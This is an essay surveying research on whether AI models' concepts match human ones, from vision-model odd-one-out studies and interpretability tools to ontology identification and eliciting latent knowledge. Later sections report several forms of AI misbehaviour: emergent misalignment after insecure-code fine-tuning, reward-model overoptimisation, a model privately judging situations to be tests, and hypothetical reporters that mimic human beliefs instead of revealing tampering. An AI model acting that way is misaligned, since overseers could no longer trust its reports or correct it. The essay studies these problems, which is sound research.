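Agreement also depends on how broad the categories are. For *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected three new sets of odd-one-out questions. One set compared things from very different categories, one compared things within a single category, and one tested the boundaries between categories. The table gives the share of questions on which each side chose the most common human answer, except in the last column, which gives how far people agreed with one another.

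| Questions | Vision models | After training on human-like choices | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| At category boundaries | 70% to 94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The weakest model, an image classifier, did barely better than chance (33.3%) on broad categories. It represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their similar colour, texture or background. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, did much better. It scored 57.4% on broad categories, compared with 61.9% for human agreement, so it covered about 84% of the distance from chance to human agreement. The corresponding figure within categories was about 75%.

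Models and people agreed most at category boundaries. This resembles Atran's middle rank of living things, the level of robins and oaks. But the highest scores came from classifiers trained on pictures people had already sorted and from models trained on captions, so we can't treat this agreement as independent.

The later Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models. Learning from a great deal of text as well as pictures was evidently not enough to close the gap.

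Muttenthaler and colleagues closed much of the gap by training models on human-like choices. They first adjusted a large vision model to imitate people's answers to the original odd-one-out questions. They then used it to answer questions about a much larger collection of photographs, and trained other models to reproduce those answers. Afterwards, on broad categories, the models matched the most common human answer more often than people matched each other, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority.

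Retraining also made the models' representations of pictures much more similar to one another. This is harmonisation, as with eClass and ETIM, and someone comparing the models later would mistake it for convergence.

Retraining also made the models better at learning new categories. Given one labelled example of each category, they improved in 32 of 40 tests. Boyd might take this as a sign that human categories help with new cases because they capture real divisions. A less interesting explanation is that people chose the categories in the tests, so a model that groups things as people do has an advantage.

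### Robins, penguins and the edges of a category

People consider some members of a category better examples than others. Most, for instance, consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They compared the internal representations of more than 40 models with human ratings from 1970s psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. The study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because researchers cannot access their representations.

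The researchers had a program group the items by how close they were in each model, then compared those groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at their best layer. Size made little difference. BERT, from 2018, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

A test of typicality measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. The layers that best separated categories were worse at ranking the items within them by typicality.

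The test of typicality may be too demanding. The distance between "robin" and "bird" in a model partly reflects how people use the two words in sentences, and a model with a low score might still answer correctly if asked which of two birds is more typical. The task also matters. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people's concepts had much the same structure whether researchers asked them to list features, rate similarity or pick the odd one out. The structure of a language model's concepts varied more from task to task. Similarities based on the model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, while those based on its odd-one-out choices accounted for 69%.

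Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people, who keep more detail. Their measure is the sum of the number of bits needed to record an item's group and the spread of items within each group. But they measured that spread in the models' own representations, and the program that formed the models' groups works by making it small. Human categories had no comparable advantage and, unsurprisingly, scored worse. When Zaslavsky and colleagues based similarity on human vision instead, they found that human colour words were close to the most efficient possible.

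Models that learn only from text have particular trouble capturing what things look and feel like. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models. The models matched people well on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but poorly on sensory and movement-related features. Models that had also learned from pictures did better on visual features.

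### Chess ideas that people lacked

A model might also have useful concepts that people don't. AlphaZero is a good place to look for them because DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it became stronger than any person by playing against itself. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal states, such as how much material each side has and how safe a king is. This is some of the best evidence of independent convergence between people and a machine because the two had no common teacher, although they had the same rules and goal.

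Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not already have. They compared its internal states along the line of play it selected with those along a worse line, and searched for a direction in its representations that separated the two. They discarded directions that described human games just as well as AlphaZero's own, and those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples.

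Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four improved. With so few players, we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than from practice with unusual puzzles. If the players did learn the concepts, then people can understand these ideas even though they were missing from human chess. That fits Wentworth's view that minds differ mainly in which concepts they use. But the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas no grandmaster could learn.

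John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people need new words for concepts like these, because if we use an existing word such as "confident" for something in a model, we may wrongly assume that it means the same thing there. They showed how to teach a language model a new word by adjusting only the numbers that represent the word until using it in a request has the intended effect. One of their words controlled the length of answers, and another made answers more varied.

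These words let people control a model, which is easier than understanding it. A person could use a word correctly in requests without knowing how the model decides what the word applies to. The chess experiment was a harder test, because the grandmasters had to apply the concepts themselves.

### Translating a model's internal states

Researchers can try to describe a model's internal states in ordinary language instead of inventing words for them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model they are studying. The first turns the numbers that make up an internal state into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *Natural language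 autoencoders*, the descriptions are unhelpful and the reconstructed numbers are far off at first, but both improve.

In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without mentioning this in its answer. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

If the second copy could recover every internal state exactly, the descriptions would have to contain all the information in those states, and we might conclude that English can express any concept the model has. But the recovery is imperfect, and it may lose concepts that have no convenient English name. The descriptions also raise a practical form of Quine's translation problem. The two copies learn together, and training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the copies could come to use a phrase in a way that works for them but misleads a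 human reader.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out words related to what a model represents at an intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It too can identify a concept only through words the model already has.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to break a network into parts people could understand and to describe how those parts interact, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses these translations in some of its monitoring of deployed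 models. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Researchers at Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding models, are more optimistic about finding human-readable parts. One neuron, or small unit of a network, became well known for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that weak tools and flaws in older networks caused much of the confusion, and that 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer of an improved vision model are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons in language models can also be described briefly and accurately.

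If they are right, parts of a network correspond to human concepts more often than most researchers had thought. But a description can fit well and still leave out rare cases. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a second role connected with tornadoes. Someone who knew only the short description would expect the neuron to behave like the concept of Colorado, and would usually be right.

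### Pictures chosen to cause disagreement

Rare disagreements between a model and a person matter when someone is looking for them. If the two disagree about one photograph in 1,000, a random sample of 100 will probably reveal no disagreement, but someone who searches a million will find about 1,000. Adversarial images come from a more efficient search. The attacker calculates how a slight change to each part of a picture would affect the classifier's answer, makes the changes that favour a wrong answer, and repeats the process. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person.

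Researchers have known since 2013 that an image designed to fool one classifier often fools another trained separately. Two classifiers can therefore agree on an answer that is wrong by human standards. High similarity between two models, even after correction for chance, does not show that either has human concepts.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues investigated why slight changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake it for something else. They altered pictures in this way, then labelled each one with the classifier's mistake. To a person, the labels were obviously wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The slight changes must have contained patterns that help to predict what is in a photograph, although people don't notice them. Some of what classifiers learn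 is therefore real but foreign to us, which counts against the view that any good predictor will settle on human concepts.

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan seemed to have brought image classifiers closer to human perception. Their classifier processed each picture at several resolutions at once and combined the answers from several of its layers. It resisted standard attacks, and the changes needed to make it give a wrong label began to look to people like the thing that label named. Kulveit cites this kind of result.

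Later that year Jie Zhang and colleagues found that much of the resistance was illusory. The classifier's randomness and its way of combining answers had hidden the information that attackers needed. Attacks designed to get around this cut its accuracy on a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories from 48% to less than 15%. This greatly weakens the claim that the classifier shares human categories, though the changes that fool it may still look more meaningful to people than those that fool other classifiers.

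Training on human judgements has produced smaller gains on an easier problem, which is classifying unaltered photographs that are easy for people but hard for classifiers. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of these photographs.

### Good, bad and helpful

The same questions apply to moral concepts, where there are fewer measurements and more is at stake. At the simplest level, language models match people quite well. Xu and colleagues found that models could recover features of a word's meaning from text, including how positive or negative it is. This is unsurprising, since people constantly express approval and disapproval in writing.

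There is also some evidence about internal structure. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. Training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Like people, the model seems to connect sabotaging someone's code with other kinds of wrongdoing, and to distinguish it from writing insecure code for a good reason.

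But a connected concept of wrongdoing can still have different boundaries from ours, and optimisation tends to expose such differences. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, rates highly. The reward model is trained on human preferences, so it contains an approximation of what people mean by a good answer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when answers are optimised for this approximation. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers more strongly for a smaller model's rating, that rating kept rising, but the large model's rating rose at first and then fell.

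The imitators' judgments had matched the large model's reasonably well on ordinary answers. The search found unusual answers on which their judgments differed, much as an attacker finds a misleading picture. Bigger imitators and more training examples delayed the problem. No human judges took part in the main comparison, and their ratings might have started to fall earlier or later than the large model's did.

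According to Lindsey, AI alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The model may have learned several local rules where people have one concept, such as honesty. It may also have the general concept but not always act on it, as is common in people. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from behaviour alone. They would need to find out whether the model's internal states represent a lie as a lie when it tells one.

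## What does the record of human schemes predict for AI?

Researchers can't yet list the concepts inside an AI model, so it would be useful if we could predict from the human record which of them will match ours. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Separately built human schemes agree in a certain pattern. They match best on concrete kinds such as organs and large animals, overlap without matching where purposes differ, and differ most over very general categories such as object and process.
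2. A person's concepts and a model's are like two human schemes in the respects that produce this pattern.
3. So a person's concepts and a model's should agree in the same pattern.

The first premise is fairly well supported for ontologies, although studies of everyday words disagree about whether concrete meanings match better across languages than abstract ones. The second premise is much more doubtful.

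### Is a model like another human scheme?

Two human schemes can agree because they mark divisions that exist in the world, because their authors share a purpose or a language, or because someone later revised them to match. The second premise requires each of these causes to work between people and models in roughly the same way as it does among people.

Language should have a stronger effect on models, because most of them learn from text that people wrote. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports that learning to predict the next word is enough to produce a human-like organisation of concepts, without contact with the things the words describe. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that people can teach each other concepts quickly when they have had similar experiences and grouped them in similar ways, because the listener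 can then work out a concept from a small amount of information. A model trained on millions of human descriptions may be able to do the same. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people find helpful, which should correct many misreadings of ordinary requests.

Much of the agreement between AI and people is inherited, as in Galton's problem. A model that copies our use of a word should match us on the kinds of case people write about, but copying gives us no reason to expect a match on cases nobody has described.

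Other differences should reduce agreement. Models that learn only from text miss much of what things look and feel like, and an image classifier only has to get labels right. A model with more memory than a person could also keep finer distinctions, or track patterns we have no concept for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol surprised leading players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move relied on a general concept that people have yet to understand.

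Harmonising a model's concepts with ours is also harder than harmonising two human schemes. The curators of eClass and ETIM could read each other's definitions, and an automated reasoner could check the merger of two data standards, IES and HQDM, for contradictions. A developer can retrain a model until it agrees with people on a set of examples, but can't read the model's definitions to check whether it would agree on others. No institution maintains a list of correspondences between a model's concepts and ours, and each new model would need a new list.

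Ordinary tests may not reveal the gaps. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a short exam can establish that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few examples expose the mistake. A model that misunderstands in ways people don't could pass the same exam and still have a different concept.

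Models learn from text that people wrote, so on familiar cases they should agree with people more than two independent human schemes would agree with each other. On unfamiliar cases they should agree less than two such schemes would, because models and people differ in senses, goals and capacity. The human record is therefore better for predicting where mismatches will occur than how many there will be.

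### When both sides use the same word

An anatomist who finds "cervical vertebra 2" in one ontology and "Axis of the Vertebra" in another knows that somebody has to check whether they match. A person and a chatbot use the same English words, so nothing prompts the person to check whether their concepts match.

Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, imagine someone who asks an AI model to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The person has in mind bold shapes and less text, but the model adds bright colours and cartoons. Both readings fit the request. If the person complains that the result is too childish, the model may change the colours when the problem was the cartoons.

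As a remedy, Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the model display its interpretation, such as bright colours, rounded letters and cartoon imagery. The person can then add something the model left out, change one of the values, or put readability ahead of novelty. The person and the model need to agree only well enough for the task. The researchers developed this proposal for designers through discussion and examples, and did not test whether it works. They also don't assume that the display faithfully reflects the model's internal state, so correcting the display could leave a deeper mismatch in place.

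In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, a made-up word that caused it to answer in a single sentence. They then asked it for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", though dictionaries don't give the word that meaning. When they asked the model for "a lack answer" without using the new word, its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Google makes both models, so their similar responses may have a common source, and a person who received such an odd request might also guess that it meant a short answer.

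In the most extreme version of this worry, all of a model's words could be false friends. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) describes two hypothetical communities that live in completely different worlds and share no concepts, but whose words occur in the same patterns. A model that learned only the patterns could not distinguish one community's concepts from the other's. The paper concludes that a language model's words are detached from their meanings. But two unrelated worlds seem very unlikely to produce the same patterns across a whole vocabulary, given how well Roads and Love could identify concepts by their positions among 100 others. The argument also doesn't cover models that learn from pictures.

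Shared words can hide differences in meaning, but people can also use them to resolve those differences. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, note that two people can talk about apples without difficulty even if one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one. People who mean different things by "democracy" can discover this by using simpler words they share. Rane and colleagues doubted that AI models yet had enough experience in common with people for us to assume that shared words work this way with them. Their examples include an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background.

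### Six predictions

If the human record is a guide to AI, the following should be true:

| Prediction | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete kinds match best | Social and moral concepts match as well, even in unfamiliar cases | Mixed |
| Categories that serve a purpose overlap without matching | Models with different training goals match people equally well | Supports it |
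| The most general categories differ most | Models separate objects, processes and qualities as people do | Almost none |
| Many correspondences are many-to-one | Most concepts pair off one to one | Supports it, but depends on the method |
| False friends cluster where names agree | Vague everyday words mislead no more often than technical ones | Examples only |
| Local matches don't guarantee that whole schemes fit | Models that agree on neighbours also agree on distances and inferences | Supports it |

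Vision models fit the prediction for concrete kinds, since they represent animals and food much as people do but represent royal and sports-related objects poorly. Text-only models don't fit it, because they recover how positive or negative a word is better than what the thing it names looks or feels like. A stable mechanism may keep a kind's properties together, as Boyd says, but a learner that never encounters the kind has to rely on what people write about it.

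The effect of purposes is clearer. As Dupré would expect, a vision model's training goal affects how well it matches people, while its size hardly matters. Where models and people differ, their concepts still seem to overlap in part. For example, one classifier's nearest equivalent of "animal" included cages and left out some animals.

The prediction about general categories is hard to test. The broad groups that people and models use, such as food and animals, match fairly well, but they are far more specific than object, process and quality. Human ontologies differ on those three categories because the people who built them adopted explicit theories about time and existence. A model may never need a theory about whether an aircraft has parts in time, and we would then have nothing to compare with the human theories.

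A model often has several concepts where people have one, as with the chatbots' separate dimensions for vegetables and nuts. But how finely a model's concepts divide depends partly on how many features researchers choose to extract.

People and chatbots use the same names for nearly everything, so almost any false friend between them will have a shared name. It is more useful to predict how the rate of false friends varies by subject. Between human schemes, identical names almost always meant a correct match in anatomy but were much less reliable in conference organisation. We should therefore expect few false friends among words like "femur" and many more among words like "event", "appealing" or "honest". None of the studies described here measured this rate for a language model.

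There is better evidence that local matches don't add up to a common scheme. Vision and language models agree much more consistently on which items are neighbours than on how far apart items are, and a language model's internal states don't always work when researchers convert them for use in another model. Landau and Keren suggest examining what a representation does in a particular task instead of comparing models in the abstract. That would be closer to testing merged schemes with a reasoner, which also checks what follows from combining them.

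### Goals in an outdated scheme

Mismatches matter most when people state an AI system's goal in one scheme and the system plans in another. An article on the forum LessWrong, *ontology identification*, illustrates this with an imaginary machine that has unlimited computing power and aims to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It seems possible to specify this goal without referring to vague human values. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the machine only has to count those atoms.

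Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and every universe the machine can represent consists of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, a person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus. The machine can't draw that conclusion, and the simplest explanation available to it is that a huge computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and would treat ours only as a means to that end.

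The article calls the missing step utility rebinding and reports that no general formula for it is known. Asking the programmers might not help, because the machine's definition of a programmer could fail in the same way. A more realistic machine would also face the problem much sooner, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent in this position as facing an ontological crisis and suggests a partial remedy. Suppose the agent's old model of the world has states with known values, given by a function U. For each state in its new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each of the old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U over those probabilities.

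To find φ, a program also looks for a map φ′ in the opposite direction, and adjusts both until each model predicts as much as possible of what the other does. For every action x, it tries to make:

- φ′T₀φ ≈ T₁, where T₀ and T₁ give the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models
- A₀φ ≈ A₁, where A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of what the agent will see in each state

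It also tries to satisfy the same conditions with the two models exchanged.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The program mapped each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. This preserved the agent's goal. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new middle position a value of 0.503, about half that of the intended position.

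Partial convergence would therefore preserve some goals and make others ambiguous. Even a mapping between schemes that works well for typical diamonds would not settle whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brain regions and abilities, we have to decide which of these we care about, and we cannot get the answer from any correspondence between schemes. De Blanc's method also becomes impractical for large ontologies and requires access to the states of both models.

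### Values that refer to our own concepts

Wentworth's pointers problem concerns a difference between two minds rather than a change in one. In *The Pointers Problem*, he observes that people value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the patterns of light that reach their eyes. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Human values are therefore functions of latent variables in human models of the world. The problem is to find which variables, if any, in the world or in an AI's model correspond to those latent variables.

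In one of his examples, an AI learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds. The person gives low marks to worlds in which news reports show mass graves, but can't object to killings that the pictures don't reveal. The AI may conclude that the person minds mass killing only when it reaches the news.

Convergence would help people and AI share some concepts. Wentworth expects even an alien to recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree provides information about others. If a human concept is a natural latent, the translation theorem guarantees that it is a function of the other mind's latents. But the theorem requires both sides to make the same predictions, and people want advanced AI largely because it will make better ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the AI's knowledge most exceeds ours.

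Some human concepts have no counterpart in an accurate model of the world. If somebody values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, even a perfect model would not help an AI satisfy that wish. When people discover that something they value doesn't exist, they revise what they value. One commenter suggests that an AI should learn which revisions we would endorse, since a mapping between models doesn't determine how to respond in such cases.

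Convergence can help an AI identify what we value, but it can't make the AI pursue those things. Another commenter thinks advanced AI will solve the problem simply by understanding English, including what a wiser speaker would want the words to mean. The reply is that an AI can understand a request without carrying it out. If developers reward it whenever somebody presses a button, it may know exactly what that person means by a safe fusion generator and still supply a design with hidden dangers.

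An approximate match may also not be enough. A follow-up post with the same main title, *The Pointers Problem*, argues that optimising an approximation of human values is almost never good enough unless the approximation is very close. The experiments with small reward models are a modest example, since the small models' ratings kept rising while the large model's fell.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

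In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out whichever plan looks best to people. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is how to train another part, the reporter, to reveal the tampering.

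Developers could train the reporter on simple cases in which people know whether the diamond is safe. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and converts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The honest model and the human simulator give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator will do better because it copies those mistakes.

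One possible solution is to favour simpler reporters. A translator needs only a dictionary between the two schemes, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the dictionary may be longer if many layers separate the AI's concepts from ours. Someone who thinks in terms of quantum fields needs a long definition of "person in the room". Convergence would shorten the dictionary, making the translator more likely to be the simpler reporter.

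Favouring faster reporters has a different weakness. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. The reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether the theft will happen, so the quickest answer may be the one that people would believe.

Christiano and colleagues used the term "ontology identification" for the part of the problem caused by the mismatch between schemes. They were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

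In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that removing the mismatch would not be enough to ensure that an AI is honest. They assume that the AI and its developers have the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Suppose the person or program checking the answers is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training may then produce one that simulates the checker instead of answering honestly. If the checker makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be a simulator.

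So even complete convergence would not guarantee honesty. But the theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal states. Those methods should be easier to develop if the states correspond to concepts we recognise.

### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that developers need to align an AI's concepts with ours before they can align its values. For example, an adult and a young child may struggle to agree on a fair division of juice if the child thinks a taller glass always holds more. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea in an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023).

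Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food. The standard method estimates only her preferences, R, from her route, ζ. Rane and colleagues also estimate T̃, her own simplified picture of how she can move around the city:

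P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The comparison of the methods used simulated walkers in simple mazes. In the hardest case, the walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because reaching it in the other two required a shortcut. The standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 people judged the same routes, their answers were much closer to the joint method's.

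This is good evidence that an observer needs to consider how someone sees a situation, but weaker evidence about concepts. By Shea's distinction, Alice may have the same concept of an unlocked building as the observer and lack a belief about this building. A walker who ignores the maze's visual distinction between walls and openings is a better example of a conceptual difference.

Later proposals don't require human and AI concepts to match completely. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would leave the two sets of concepts different and invent words for the important ones. Subramonyam and colleagues would repair mismatches during each task. Both approaches are more like linking ontologies than merging them, and both work only if someone notices where the concepts differ.

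### The hopeful and the worried reading

Hopeful researchers emphasise how much people and models already share. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "automatic convergence" for the view that larger models and more data will close the remaining gap, just as they turned programs that could barely write a coherent paragraph into capable writers and programmers. Wentworth's hope depends on what the world is like rather than on scale. If natural abstractions work as he expects, most human concepts will have a findable counterpart in any capable model. Kulveit adds that if a model's concept of good is natural in this strong sense, a capable enough learner might come close to goodness from human data alone.

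Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines can do things that people can't, because we will lack the concepts behind those abilities. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where parts of a model's reasoning match no human concept at any level of detail. Kulveit fears that moral concepts that seem to be shared could diverge under strong optimisation.

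The record of human schemes gives mixed evidence on whether AI and human concepts will converge. People have found thousands of correspondences between schemes that nobody designed to match, and these were often good enough for exchanging records. But links that cause no trouble individually can still make a merged ontology incoherent. Tests on ordinary examples will therefore tend to suggest that AI and human concepts match, whether or not they do. To find out, researchers could check whether more capable models disagree with people less often on cases chosen to be unfamiliar, such as situations that arise only after a long search for a highly rated answer.
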